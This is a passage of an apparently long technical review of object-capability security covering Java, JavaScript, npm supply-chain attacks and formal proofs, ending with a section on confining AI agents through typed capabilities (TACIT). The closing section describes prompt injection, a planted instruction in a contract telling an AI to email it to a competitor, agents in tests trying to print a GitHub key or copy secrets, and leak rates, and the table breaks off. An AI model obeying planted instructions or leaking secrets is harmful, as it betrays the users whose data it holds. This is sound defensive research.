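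Layers can also make a successful attack less likely, as in Cloudflare's response to Spectre. The processor can label regions of memory with protection keys and block access from code that holds a different key. About 12 keys are available for customers' programs. If Cloudflare assigned them at random, an attacker's program would have a different key from a given victim's in 11 cases out of 12. This is the 92 per cent protection rate that Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes.

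That rate applies to one attempt. If an attacker could restart the program and get a new random key each time, the chance of matching the victim's key at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, or about 58 per cent. Cloudflare also limits how far a program's pointers can reach and assigns keys in rotation, so that no two programs within reach of each other in memory share a key.

Separate machines do not guarantee independent failures either. Cloudflare's servers use very similar AMD processors, and Schwarzl and colleagues point out that an attack tuned on one server will probably work on the others without adjustment.

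## Can existing languages be made to follow the rules, and has it worked?

The connectivity rules protect a program only if its language offers no way around them. E's designers wrote a new language to achieve this, and later projects removed the dangerous parts of Java and JavaScript. In both cases, most of the difficulty has come from libraries and existing code.

### E, CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser

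E began at Electric Communities, a company that released it as open source when its business plans changed. Marc Stiegler then led the work on CapDesk, the desktop with the powerbox. Programs for CapDesk have to be written in E. A separate tool, Polaris, ran existing Windows programs such as Excel, each in its own Windows account with little access. When the user opened a spreadsheet, Polaris gave Excel's account access to that file. Miller reports that Polaris users regularly left spreadsheet macros enabled because they no longer feared their own documents. CapDesk held all of the user's authority, so a flaw in it could still expose everything.

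The DarpaBrowser, a web browser for CapDesk, was a harder test. It was meant to be safe even if the plug-in that displayed the pages was malicious. DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a security review by David Wagner and Dean Tribble in 2002. Miller says they found "many vulnerabilities" in the work.

Mettler, Wagner and Close describe one cause in *Joe-E*. E programs used Java's libraries, which contain many methods that provide ambient authority. E's developers had gone through the libraries and recorded which methods were safe, a process called taming. The reviewers found that the developers had allowed a number of methods that broke the capability rules. A hostile plug-in needs only one such method, so E's own rules for references could not make up for the mistakes.

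Tribble had designed earlier capability languages with Miller, so the review was not fully independent, but that makes its criticism more credible. Miller calls the DarpaBrowser a proof of concept, not yet a practical browser.

### Joe-E, a smaller Java

Wagner went on to help design Joe-E, a subset of Java. A checking program reads the source code and rejects anything outside the subset, but it doesn't change the code. Every Joe-E program is therefore also a Java program and runs with the usual Java tools. These are the main restrictions:

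| Java feature | What hostile code could do with it | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Native methods | Run machine code that ignores Java's rules | No new ones |
| Reflection that ignores `private` | Read another object's private state | Not available |
| Static variables | Pass references between unconnected objects | They must hold data that can never change |
| Exceptions that contain references | Receive a reference that its holder meant to keep | Exceptions can contain only unchangeable data |
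| `finalize()` | Rescue an object that its own constructor rejected | Programs cannot define it |
| Catching errors, and `finally` | Use an object that ran out of memory halfway through a change | Not allowed |
| Library methods such as opening a file by name | Use ambient authority | Taming leaves them out |

The `finalize()` problem shows how obscure these loopholes can be. Suppose a class called `OddInt` holds an odd number, and its constructor throws an exception if it receives an even one:

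1. An attacker writes a subclass of `OddInt` that passes 0 to the constructor.
2. The constructor throws an exception, but a partly built object already exists in memory.
3. The garbage collector prepares to discard the object and first runs its `finalize()` method, which the attacker wrote.
4. That method stores a reference to the object in a variable. The attacker now has an `OddInt` that contains 0.

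The constructor's code looks correct, and a reviewer who read only that class would probably miss the attack.

Joe-E also had to tame Java's `File` class. A reference to one file should give access to that file alone, but `getParentFile()` returns the directory above it, and repeated calls lead to the whole file system. Joe-E leaves this method out. Programs need the constructor that opens a named file inside a given directory, but if the directory is `null`, Java treats the name as a full path and can open any file. Joe-E replaces this constructor with a version that first checks for `null`.

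Mettler and colleagues describe the difficulty of taming as a "substantial weakness" of their approach. They checked each method before allowing it, but still thought they might have allowed one they shouldn't have.

Two case studies tested whether the Joe-E subset was usable. In one, researchers converted an existing library for reading web pages, which had more than 10,000 lines. The other was Waterken, Close's server for web applications that must be protected from one another, with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. The ordinary Java can break any of Joe-E's guarantees, so it needs the most careful review.

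Waterken also shows how Joe-E's checker can reduce a reviewer's work. The server saves an application's data after each turn, and it would miss a change if the application kept a reference to an object and changed the object later. Waterken requires the code that runs during a turn, and whatever it returns, to be immutable. The checker enforces this, so the reviewer doesn't have to check every application for this mistake.

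Mettler and colleagues found that Joe-E's restrictions caused them no serious problems, but they already knew how to program with capabilities. They expected other programmers to need training, and they did not try to make existing Java programs easy to convert. Two programs by specialists show that people can write substantial software in Joe-E, but they don't show whether ordinary teams would want to use it.

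### From Caja to Hardened JavaScript

A web page often contains scripts from several companies, and each script can normally do anything the page can. Google's Caja project tried to confine such scripts. According to a first-hand account, *Google Caja*, the idea grew out of a proposed browser in which users could drag one object onto another. Dragging a bakery onto a map might give the map access to the bakery, or the bakery access to the map, and the designers needed a way to control which object got access.

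Caja defined a safe subset of JavaScript and translated existing scripts into it. A competing project, ADsafe, defined a stricter subset for advertisements, and a program could check their code against it without rewriting anything.

Google shut Caja down in January 2021 because of known vulnerabilities and a lack of maintenance. Caja stood between each script and the browser, so its developers had to understand every browser feature that a script might reach. Joe-E's developers had the same problem with Java's libraries, but browsers change constantly, so a safe sandbox may become unsafe after its developers stop working on it.

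Hardened JavaScript, which grew out of Caja, depends less on translation. It deals with a problem that Java doesn't have, which is that JavaScript programs can replace the language's own built-in operations. In the shared message log, `write` adds a message by calling the `push` operation that all lists share. Bob can run this:

`Array.prototype.push = function () {}`

The log then records nothing, although Bob has not touched the log itself. Hardened JavaScript prevents this and similar attacks in three ways:

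- **Frozen built-ins.** Before any other code runs, the system makes the shared built-in objects unchangeable.
- **Compartments.** Each compartment has its own global object, with no network or file access unless the code that created the compartment put it there. This gives JavaScript loader isolation.
- **`harden`.** This function freezes an object together with everything reachable from it. JavaScript's own `Object.freeze(log)` stops Bob from replacing `log.write`, but Bob can still change properties of the function, such as `log.write.apply`.

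Freezing built-in objects can break harmless packages. Some alter these objects on purpose, for example to add newer features to an older browser, and they fail if they run after the freeze.

### How JavaScript sandboxes leak

A common weakness of sandboxes of this kind is that an object from outside can get in, and the confined code can then follow its properties to something powerful. The design tool Figma ran third-party plug-ins in an early JavaScript sandbox of this family, but changed its approach in 2019 after researchers found ways out. It now runs them in a separate JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs.

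Node.js, the usual system for running JavaScript on servers, has a module called `vm` that gives code a separate set of globals. Van Cutsem warns that `vm` isn't meant for untrusted code. On the discussion site Hacker News, a maintainer of the software behind compartments acknowledged that whoever sets up a compartment still has many ways to put something dangerous in it.

These flaws are consistent with the object-capability model, because under its rules a reference that leaks into a sandbox gives access. They also show how hard it is to find every such reference in a language and browser that weren't designed for this purpose.

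### One policy for each package

Hardened JavaScript is mainly used to defend against attacks through packages. Programmers get most of their JavaScript from npm, a public registry of reusable code. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) cites research showing that using a package means trusting, on average, 79 others published by 40 maintainers. Each package normally runs with the full authority of the application that includes it.

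LavaMoat, a tool from the makers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, puts each package in its own compartment. A policy file lists the global objects, the built-in modules and the other packages that each package may use. LavaMoat can generate the file by analysing the code. Obici, in *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, gives the policy for chalk, a package that colours text:

```
"chalk": {
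  "globals": {
    "navigator.userAgent": true,
    "navigator.userAgentData": true
  }
}
```

In a browser, chalk can find out which browser it is running in and nothing else.

Such a policy is a fixed list of rights and, as with any such list, whoever writes it can't know in advance which file a user will pick. Its advantage is that nobody has to rewrite the packages. References that packages pass to one another while running still follow the usual rules.

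A policy lists permissions, so it can understate a package's authority. Cornelissen and Balliu's tool, NodeShield, addresses this by listing what a package and all its dependencies need when a developer reviews it. But at run time, it gives each package only the permissions that package itself needs.

### The npm attack of September 2025

In early September 2025, attackers used a phishing email to take over at least one npm maintainer's account and published malicious versions of 18 packages, including chalk. Together the packages had more than two billion downloads a week, according to *How Cloudflare’s client-side security made the npm supply chain attack a non-event*. One of them, `is-arrayish`, had 73.8 million weekly downloads by the United Nations University's count. It only checks whether a value resembles a list, which requires no outside access.

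The malicious code ran in the browsers of people who visited affected websites. It looked for a cryptocurrency wallet and tried to redirect payments to the attackers. A policy made from the clean version of chalk would have affected each step differently:

| What the malware did | What it needed | Under chalk's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a wallet | The global `window.ethereum` | Not available |
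| Changed payment addresses in data from websites | To replace the page's `fetch` function | Fails, because the global object is frozen |
| Changed the address in a payment request | Access to the wallet | Not available |
| Chose the attackers' address that looked most like the real one | Only calculation on text | Allowed |

Obici ran the malicious version of chalk under this policy, and the package stopped with an error when it tried to replace `fetch`. The calculation in the last row would have worked, but it is harmless without the actions in the other rows.

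The malware changed addresses inside the page's normal traffic and did not need to contact a new server. Websites therefore could not have stopped the attack with the existing browser setting that limits which servers a page may contact, although a commenter on Hacker News suggested they could.

### What a policy would let through

The attack was a favorable case for LavaMoat because chalk needs so little access. Obici's article includes another sample policy, which allows a package for the Ethereum blockchain to use `fetch`. Attackers who took over that package could send whatever data it received to their own server without violating the policy.

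A package can also misuse the data it is given. If a wallet used chalk to colour a payment address before showing it to the user, a malicious chalk could return a different address. Chalk also reads environment variables to check whether the terminal supports colour, and on a server these often contain passwords and access tokens. Commenters on Hacker News thought stealing them would have earned the attackers far more. A policy would stop chalk from sending them over the network, but not from adding them to text the program writes to a public log.

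If a developer generates the policy while a malicious version of a package is installed, LavaMoat will record the access the malware needs as legitimate. LavaMoat has a plug-in for Webpack, a tool that bundles code for browsers. The plug-in's author said that developers can switch the protection off while they work and use it for their final builds. This is convenient but leaves the developer's own machine exposed.

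The largest gap is installation, because npm lets packages run scripts as soon as someone installs them, before the application has started and outside any compartment. Of 1,635 malicious packages that Cornelissen and Balliu collected, 1,594 attacked during installation and 41 when the program ran. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, describes a worm called ChainDrop that came with a working package. The only visible signs were two extra files and a script that npm would run automatically.

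LavaMoat's separate allow-scripts tool blocks installation scripts unless the developer approves them. Based on these figures, it would prevent far more known attacks than the compartments, and it needs no object-capability language. But attackers may favor installation scripts because they are easy to use, and could switch to the packages' ordinary code if more developers blocked the scripts.

Obici estimates that the attackers had stolen about $1,000 after two days, and a commenter on Hacker News put the total at about $500. Commenters credited the small loss to quick detection, wallets that warned their users, and lock files, which keep a project on the exact package versions it already has. The loss is therefore not evidence that package policies work. Obici's test is better evidence, but it covers only one piece of malware, which was written without LavaMoat in mind. Obici's company,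 OtterSec, had audited the Webpack plug-in in late 2024 and found flaws that would let attackers bypass its protection.

### What package policies cost

The available measurements come from tools that resemble LavaMoat but are less strict. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) tested 20 popular command-line applications. All worked without changes and slowed down by less than 1 per cent, compared with more than 20 per cent for earlier isolation tools. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) reports that its tool took a median of about half a second to generate a policy and added 198 milliseconds to a program's startup time.

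NodeShield is the most thoroughly tested. It sorts sensitive operations into seven groups, such as network access and running other programs, and each package may use only the groups in its policy. Cornelissen and Balliu call these groups "capabilities", but they are categories of access and not references. The results were:

- **Speed.** Servers took less than a millisecond longer to answer a request, though the busiest handled up to 360 fewer requests a second.
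- **Effort.** Developers had to review fewer than one of these categories per package update on average, and between 0 and 13 for a new package.
- **Compatibility.** Most Node.js software worked, but some programming patterns in real use did not.
- **Protection.** NodeShield stopped 66 of 67 malware samples.

The protection figure should be interpreted with care. For packages that turned malicious in an update, the researchers used a policy made from the last clean version, which is a realistic test. But 37 of the packages were malicious from the start and had no clean version. One of the tests for these gave the package no access at all. A developer who accepted an automatically generated policy for a new package would not get that protection.

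NodeShield also leaves JavaScript's built-in objects unfrozen, because freezing them would break some harmless packages. One package can therefore still tamper with operations that another uses. NodeShield is built on Node's `vm` module, which code can escape, but it removes sensitive functions from the outer environment as well, so escaped code has little to use.

Cornelissen and Balliu expect stricter sandboxes such as LavaMoat to protect better than simpler tools, but to run more slowly, raise more false alarms and need longer policies. The simpler tools' low figures on those last three measures are therefore only a lower limit for LavaMoat.

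### Where adoption stands in 2026

JavaScript still has no standard way to isolate a module, as Van Cutsem notes in his 2026 lecture. TC39, the committee that standardises the language, considered an earlier version of Hardened JavaScript around 2015, but the effort stalled. Its supporters have since divided the work into smaller proposals. ShadowRealm would give code a separate set of built-in objects, and Compartments would let several pieces of code share one frozen set. Compartments is at Stage 1 of a process in which finished features reach Stage 4.

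Several companies use Hardened JavaScript without waiting for a standard. Van Cutsem lists Agoric, Salesforce and Moddable, which makes software for small devices. Endo, a related project, runs hardened code on servers.

WebAssembly starts out stricter than JavaScript. It has loader isolation because a module can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. The component model builds on this by letting modules written in different languages work together without sharing memory. Components pass each other handles to things such as open files. A handle works like a position in Dennis and Van Horn's C-list, so a component gains nothing by guessing numbers.

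WASI 0.2, a set of standard interfaces for files, clocks and networks, adopted the component model in January 2024. Early use has mostly been in server systems. The protection applies only between components, so if a programmer compiles a C program and all its libraries into one component, a bug in any library can still corrupt the rest.

Some object-capability ideas have also reached programmers who may not know the term. A recent copy of the community's catalogue, *awesome ocap*, includes a Cloudflare article explaining why its Workers programs receive live objects in their settings. For example, a program gets an object that represents its database instead of the traditional address and password.

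### Why so few programmers use it

Compatibility with existing code is the most convincing explanation for why some approaches were adopted and others weren't. E and Joe-E asked programmers to write new software, and few did. LavaMoat works with existing packages unchanged, and it is the approach that has reached working products. Miller anticipated this in his dissertation, where he wrote that people can limit an old program's authority from outside without changing it, but cannot make it divide that authority sensibly among its own parts. For example, Polaris could confine Excel to one spreadsheet, but every part of Excel could still access that spreadsheet.

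Usability also matters, though it is hard to separate from the problem of old code. Langley examined several capability systems in *A Practical UNIX Capability System* (2005) and found them excellent but with "too high a barrier to entry". LavaMoat's users don't need the training that Joe-E called for, but they must read policies and work out why a package has stopped working.

Process sandboxes offered much of the benefit with less disruption. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008) describes a browser with two parts. One displays web pages and runs with few rights, and the other deals with the operating system. This design reduces the harm from serious attacks without breaking existing websites. The DarpaBrowser had a similar aim and divided authority more finely, but it had to be written in E.

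Programmers seem reluctant to adopt any fine-grained protection inside a process, not just capabilities. Java's Security Manager, for example, restricted code inside a process by checking a central policy before sensitive operations. It came with every copy of Java and did not require a new style of programming, but few developers used it, and Java's maintainers permanently disabled it in 2025.

Process sandboxes do not solve the npm problem, however, because an application's packages normally all run in the same process. A developer could put every package in its own process, but the packages would then have to exchange messages instead of making ordinary calls. The Webpack plug-in's author argues that compartments add very little overhead compared with that. Several of the companies that have accepted this overhead handle cryptocurrency, where one bad package can lose a customer's money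 within minutes and nobody can reverse the payment.

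## What has been proved about programs built this way?

A test shows how a program responds to attacks that somebody has thought of, as when Obici ran the malicious version of chalk under a policy. A proof must also cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Ordinary verification uses the specification of the called code to reason about a call. But an object that accepts references from untrusted sources may call code that has no specification and was written to do harm.

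Suppose a programmer writes checks into an object's code, such as "this number is even". The object is robustly safe if those checks never fail, whatever program anyone puts around it. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017), took this notion from research on security protocols. It makes precise what Morris had asked for in 1973. Write P for the object and C[P] for a complete program that places P inside other code C. P is robustly safe if:

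for every C in Adv and every state s that C[P] can reach, no check has failed in s

Adv is the set of all code that contains no checks and no memory addresses of its own. Without the ban on checks, an attacker could make a check fail just by writing one that is always false. The ban on addresses models the rule that code cannot forge references.

### Isolation from the graph alone

*Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2010) begins with attacks on JavaScript filters that websites were using. One filter, ADsafe, let advertisements create page elements but not `script` elements, which can run any code. Its library checked that the requested name was not "script" before creating the element, but an attacker could supply an object that converted to the string "div" during the check and "script" during creation. On Facebook, two applications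 could exchange messages through a property on a built-in function they shared.

To rule out such failures, Maffeis and colleagues define a component's authority as a set of reads and writes that includes everything it might do. They then prove three results:

1. If a language is capability-safe, meaning roughly that authority spreads only along references, then running one component cannot give another more than the two already had, plus access to newly created objects.
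2. In such a language, components cannot interfere if none starts with authority to write what a later one may read.
3. The core of Cajita, the strict JavaScript subset inside Caja, is capability-safe if its functions for reading and writing properties meet certain conditions.

The theorem covers components that run one after another. If one loops forever, the rest never start, but the definition still counts them as isolated. The third result also concerns Cajita's design rather than its code. Maffeis and colleagues had to infer that design from the published code.

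### Patterns in a model checker

Isolation is too strict for components that are meant to share something. In *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (2010), Murray examined the patterns programmers use for sharing, including trademarks, sealers and membranes. Murray described them in CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that exchange messages, and checked the descriptions automatically with a program called FDR. Each description specifies how the pattern's own objects behave and lets every other object do anything the capability rules allow.

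This method can find bugs that occur when a stranger's code calls an object again before an earlier call has finished, as the finance application did to the status holder. FDR checks only small systems of fixed size, but Murray shows how to extend many of the results to systems of any size. One pattern analysed this way was a data diode, a one-way channel like the one Cassie built between two clearance levels, and the analysis led to a fix in its implementation.

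Murray argues that a sensible analysis of information flow must assume that objects influence each other only through overt interactions, so it leaves out influence through timing. FDR cannot precisely test every claim that something will eventually happen, so Murray sometimes tests a stronger condition that implies the claim. FDR also checks a description of the pattern, so a programmer can still make a mistake when turning the pattern into code.

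### Why reachability is not enough

Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (2016), argue that Maffeis and colleagues' definition of a capability-safe language is too weak. One of their examples is a ticket dispenser, shown here in simplified JavaScript:

```
function ticketDispenser(attacker) {
  let o = 0
  function dispense() { const v = o; o = v + 2; return v }
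  attacker(dispense)
  return o
}
```

If the attacker's code finishes, the result should be a non-negative even number, because `dispense` can only add 2. But the attacker has a reference to `dispense`, which has a reference to `o`, so under the topological bound alone, the attacker might affect `o` in any way.

The proof that this bound is too weak uses an imaginary language feature, `deepInspect`, which returns all the references an object holds:

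1. The attacker runs `deepInspect(dispense)` and gets a direct reference to `o`.
2. The attacker sets `o` to −7.

The language still satisfies the topological bound, because a chain of references already led from the attacker to `o`. But encapsulation has failed, and the dispenser returns −7. Devriese (2016) calls the bound "fundamentally insufficient" in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, a message announcing the work to other capability researchers. Miller had used the bound only as a safe overestimate, so the criticism applies to people who treat it as a definition.

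Devriese and colleagues replace it with a property they call effect parametricity. Someone chooses a rule about effects, such as "print only capital letters". The rule must meet three conditions:

- Code that does nothing obeys it.
- If two pieces of code obey it, so does running one after the other.
- Using any basic capability that the code is allowed to have obeys it.

The theorem is that if everything a piece of code can use obeys the rule, the code obeys it too. If a program's only access to the printer is through a function that refuses lowercase letters, the program cannot print lowercase letters. The theorem does not cover a rule such as "always return 7", because no choice of references can force unknown code to return 7.

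With this method they prove the dispenser correct, as well as a program in which one stranger can only add items to a shared stack and another can only remove them. As with Cassie's integer check, the second proof requires the stack to accept only plain data.

These are pen-and-paper proofs about individual programs written in a subset of a small language that models JavaScript. They do not guarantee that the attacker's code ever returns.

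### A number that must stay even

Swasey and colleagues wanted to prove a pattern correct once and reuse the result in every program that contains it. Their system, OCPL, is a program logic, a set of rules for deriving statements about code. A computer checked all their proofs, including those for sealers, caretakers and membranes.

OCPL depends on low values, which are values from which no code can extract a reference to private memory. Numbers are low. A function is low if, for any low argument, it runs without failing a check and either returns a low value or never returns. The main theorem is that P is robustly safe if there is an OCPL proof that P returns only low values.

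One of their examples uses a caretaker to share a variable `r` that strangers must always find even. This is a simplified version:

```
let r = 0
let enabled = true
function read()   { assume(enabled); assert(isEven(r)); return r }
function write(n) { assume(enabled); assume(isEven(n)); r = n }
function use() {
  lock.acquire()
  enabled = false
  assert(isEven(r))
  r = 1
  r = 0
  enabled = true
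  lock.release()
}
```

The unknown code gets `read`, `write` and `use`, but not `r`, `enabled` or `lock`. `assert` is a check that must never fail, and `assume` halts the calling thread for good if its condition is false. (The original has a second lock, which keeps `enabled` from changing in the middle of a read or write.)

The invariant is that `r` is even whenever `enabled` is true. The proof assumes nothing about the unknown code except that it belongs to Adv, so its arguments can be any low values. Each function then has to preserve the invariant:

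- **`read`** continues only if `enabled` is true, so `r` is even and the check succeeds. The result is a number, which is low.
- **`write`** may receive anything, but it changes `r` only if the argument is an even number.
- **`use`** sets `enabled` to false, which gives it sole control of `r`. It can then make `r` odd, provided that it makes `r` even again before it sets `enabled` back to true.

All three functions are therefore low, and by the theorem no check can fail in any surrounding program. A proof like this would fail for the faulty membranes in Miller's slides, because switching them off would not have given anyone sole control.

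Now suppose that a programmer changes `use` to call an unknown function `f` between `r = 1` and `r = 0`, when the number is odd:

1. `f` has no reference to `r`, so it can try to reach the number only through the three functions.
2. If `f` calls `read` or `write`, its thread halts, because `enabled` is false.
3. If `f` calls `use`, it waits forever for a lock that its own caller holds.

If `f` returns, `r` is still 1, and `use` changes it to an even number before any other code can read it. So the invariant holds, but `f` can hang the program. OCPL permits this because these proofs don't guarantee that a call involving unknown code will finish.

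The work on sealers also revealed a problem with the design that Morris proposed in 1973, in which a sealed box is a function. Suppose an attacker has boxes containing the intervals [8, 9] and [1, 2]. The attacker can write a function that behaves like the first box the first time it is opened and like the second box the next time. A library that opens this function once to read the minimum and again to read the maximum gets 8 and 2, so a check that the minimum is no greater than the maximum fails. The same trick defeated ADsafe. The library can prevent it by opening the box once, sealing the contents in a new box and using that. Boxes that are just empty objects, like those in the mint, don't have this problem because they have no behaviour to change.

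Proofs in OCPL show that private data is protected from corruption, but not that it stays secret. The model language has functions, memory and threads, but is far simpler than JavaScript. Swasey and colleagues say that the proofs are often tedious and that realistic languages will need more research and better automation.

### What must not happen without the key

A specification usually says what is enough to cause an effect. For example, if a caller presents an account's key, `transfer` moves the money. A necessity specification says what the effect requires, in this case that the balance cannot fall unless some outside object has the key. Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about External Calls*, show why the difference matters with three versions of an account. All three have the same `transfer`, but they have different operations for setting the key:

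| Version | When `set` changes the key | Can someone without the key take the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Only if the account has no key yet | No |
| Bad | Always | Yes |
| Fine | If the caller presents the current key | No |

To steal from an account in the bad version, an attacker creates a new key, sets it as the account's key and calls `transfer` with it. A reviewer who checked `transfer` alone would find nothing wrong. A necessity specification applies to the whole module, so it catches the problem in `set`.

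An earlier logic for such specifications covered only modules that never call unknown code. The 2025 paper removes this limit. In its main example, a shop requests payment from a buyer by calling `buyer.pay(account, price)`. The buyer's code is unknown, so the shop needs a guarantee that the call cannot empty its account.

Drossopoulou and colleagues call a key protected if no outside object that the running code can reach holds a reference to it, and nobody is passing it to outside code. The module promises to preserve this condition for every account a and amount b:

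a's key is protected, and a's balance is at least b

If the condition is true when outside code starts running, it must be true whenever outside code runs until that call returns. The proof for the shop goes like this:

1. Before the call, no outside object that the buyer can reach holds the key.
2. During the call, the buyer's code can reach only what it could already reach, what the arguments lead to, and new objects. The account leads only to the module's own objects and to plain data, so the key is protected.
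3. Every public operation of the module preserves the condition.
4. The balance is therefore no lower when the call returns.

The buyer may still have paid nothing, so the shop compares the balances before it sends the goods. The promise lasts only until the call returns, because code elsewhere may legitimately hold the key. A permanent promise would stop even the owner from spending the money.

A computer checked the proof that the good version meets its specification for the key and the balance. The proof assumes a logic for ordinary statements and some standard facts about types. The model language is sequential and has no exceptions or inheritance.

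### From the model to the running program

Attacks on real languages often use features that the models leave out. For example, Joe-E's rules about exceptions and running out of memory deal with problems that cannot arise in OCPL's language, which has no exceptions and always has memory for a new object. Similarly, the plain Java counter failed because its numbers have a maximum value, but the proof about the ticket dispenser assumes that numbers can grow without limit.

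These models of programming languages have no clock or cache either, so Spectre can read the private data of a program proved robustly safe without contradicting any of the theorems.

Proofs about source code also assume that the compiler or language engine works correctly. An attacker who exploits a memory fault in V8 can get the addresses that the definition of Adv rules out. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on a compiler by reasoning about a capability machine, a processor that enforces capabilities itself. Its computer-checked logic includes a contract that holds for any untrusted code on the machine. The logic also covers attestation, in which an isolated component proves its identity to others that don't trust it. The results still assume that the physical processor behaves like the formal model, which adds features from a recent hardware proposal to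 an earlier model.

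## Can an AI agent be made to act only through capabilities?

A proof of robust safety covers any program that surrounds an object, including a program that a language model wrote. An AI agent is software in which a language model decides what to do and calls tools, such as functions that read files or send email. An agent usually calls one tool at a time, and the model reads each result before choosing the next call. If an attacker has planted instructions in a result, the model may follow them. This attack is called prompt injection.

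In the alternative design, the model writes a program for the task, and the program can affect the outside world only through references that somebody placed in its scope. This limit holds whether the model misunderstood the request, made a programming mistake or obeyed an attacker.

Controlling which references an agent holds does not by itself prevent leaks. If an agent's program holds references to both a password file and the network, it can send out the passwords, and a sandbox that permits both actions will not stop it. Cassie avoided this by running Max's calculator without a reference to the network. An agent's program needs the same separation between its parts, and one way to get it is a type system that records which capabilities each function can use.

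### Capture checking

Capture checking is such a type system, and Scala 3 includes it as an experimental feature. Suppose `f` is a reference to a file. This function writes text to it:

`(s: String) => f.write(s)`

The function's type is `String ->{f} Unit`. It takes a string, may use `f`, and returns nothing useful (`Unit`). The braces contain the capture set, the capabilities that a value can use.

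| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | No capabilities, so the function is pure |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | At most `f` |
| `String => Unit` | Any capabilities |

A pure function can be used anywhere the other two are allowed. But if a program requires a pure function and receives one that uses `f`, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. Hiding the file inside another object doesn't avoid this check. If a logger holds `f`, the logger's type lists `f` too, so a function that uses the logger is not pure.

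In *What's in the Box*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025) extended the system to capabilities stored in lists and other collections, where earlier attempts had let some unsafe programs through. They used Lean, a proof checker, to verify that the rules of a small core language are sound and that capabilities cannot escape their scope. A pen-and-paper proof connects this core to notation closer to real Scala. They also converted Scala's standard collections library, changing fewer than 5 per cent of its about 30,000 lines.

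### Secrets in a wrapper

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply capture checking to agents in a system called TACIT. The agent submits Scala code, and TACIT runs it only if it compiles. Secret data reaches the code inside a wrapper, which in simplified form is:

```
class Classified[T] {
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
}
```

The operation `map` applies a function to the secret and wraps the result again. Since the function must be pure, it can count the words in a secret document but cannot print them, save them to a file or send them anywhere. Another operation takes the secret out, but it requires a capability that the agent lacks.

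If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the real text on a separate channel, while the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`. This also works over a long conversation, because values stay wrapped from one request to the next.

Access to files lasts only as long as a block of code:

```
requestFileSystem("/data") { access("/data/a.txt").read() }
requestFileSystem("/data") { () => access("/data/a.txt").read() }
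```

The first line returns the file's text, and the compiler accepts it. The second returns a function that would read the file later, and the compiler rejects it because the function's type would have to include a capability that exists only inside the block. The types limit how long access lasts, but the agent's own code names the directory, so any limit on which directory it can access has to come from the library.

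Some features of full Scala could stop the compiler from tracking a capability. For example, an unchecked type cast could relabel a function that writes to a file as pure. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in "safe mode", which forbids unchecked casts and reflection and allows global objects only if they are safe. Unlike Miller's model, TACIT allows global capabilities, because a function that uses one has to list it in its type.

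Safe mode permits exceptions because banning them would be impractical. TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap. Following Joe-E, it also forbids exceptions that contain capabilities.

### Comparing two contracts

Odersky and colleagues describe a user who wants a summary of what has changed between secret contracts. The agent gets a document database, an output file, a `diff` function that compares texts, and a `summarize` function that consults a second language model. With two contracts, the program might be:

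```
val both    = oldContract.aggregate(newContract)
val summary = both.map((a, b) => summarize(diff(a, b)))
out.writeClassified(summary)
```

1. The database supplies both contracts in wrappers, and `aggregate` combines them into one.
2. `map` runs the function on the two texts. The function is pure because `diff` and `summarize` take text, return text and use no capabilities.
3. The summary comes back in a wrapper, and the program writes it to a protected file.

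Now suppose that the agent tries to print the old contract so that its own model can read it:

`both.map((a, b) => println(a))`

Printing requires an input and output capability, here called `io`. `map` requires a function of type `(Text, Text) -> Unit`, but the program passes it one of type `(Text, Text) ->{io} Unit`. The compiler rejects the program before any of the code runs, so nothing leaks.

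Agents wrote code like this in the experiments. One tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`. Another used `map` to write secret recommendations to a file in the secrets directory. That agent may have been acting honestly and chosen the wrong operation. The compiler rejected both attempts for the same reason.

A contract could also contain an instruction for any AI system to email the text to a competitor. Only the second model reads the contract, and it has no tools, so the instruction can at worst produce a misleading summary.

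### What TACIT relies on

TACIT relies on the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, a library of about 1,000 lines, and the model that reads the secrets. That model must not carry text from one request to another, and Scala's types cannot check that it doesn't. The agent must also have no other tools, since a separate command line would let it bypass TACIT.

The Lean proofs cover the core type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet proved that safe mode delivers its promised guarantees.

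The library could also contain mistakes like those reviewers found in the DarpaBrowser. Programmers can mark a module as safe even though it uses forbidden features inside, and they are responsible for making sure it is safe.

Scala's library contained a mistake of this general kind. In *Classifying Capabilities*, Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) examined `Try`, which runs some code and stores either its result or the exception it threw. The library declared the stored value pure, but a program can use it to throw the exception again later, so it keeps some of the original code's ability to affect control flow. They gave `Try` an accurate type and proved the extended system sound in Lean. TACIT uses `Try` to contain exceptions, although this mistake concerns control flow, not the leaking of secrets.

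TACIT doesn't cover covert channels such as timing. Scala's types also can't restrict other programs that the agent starts. For those programs, TACIT has only a list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox.

### Tests of TACIT

The safety test used a software project with a directory of keys and confidential documents. Odersky and colleagues paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted attacks and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be entitled to them. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets as plain text and once with them wrapped. These are the numbers of trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output:

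| Model | Kind of trial | Plain text | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted attack | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious request | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
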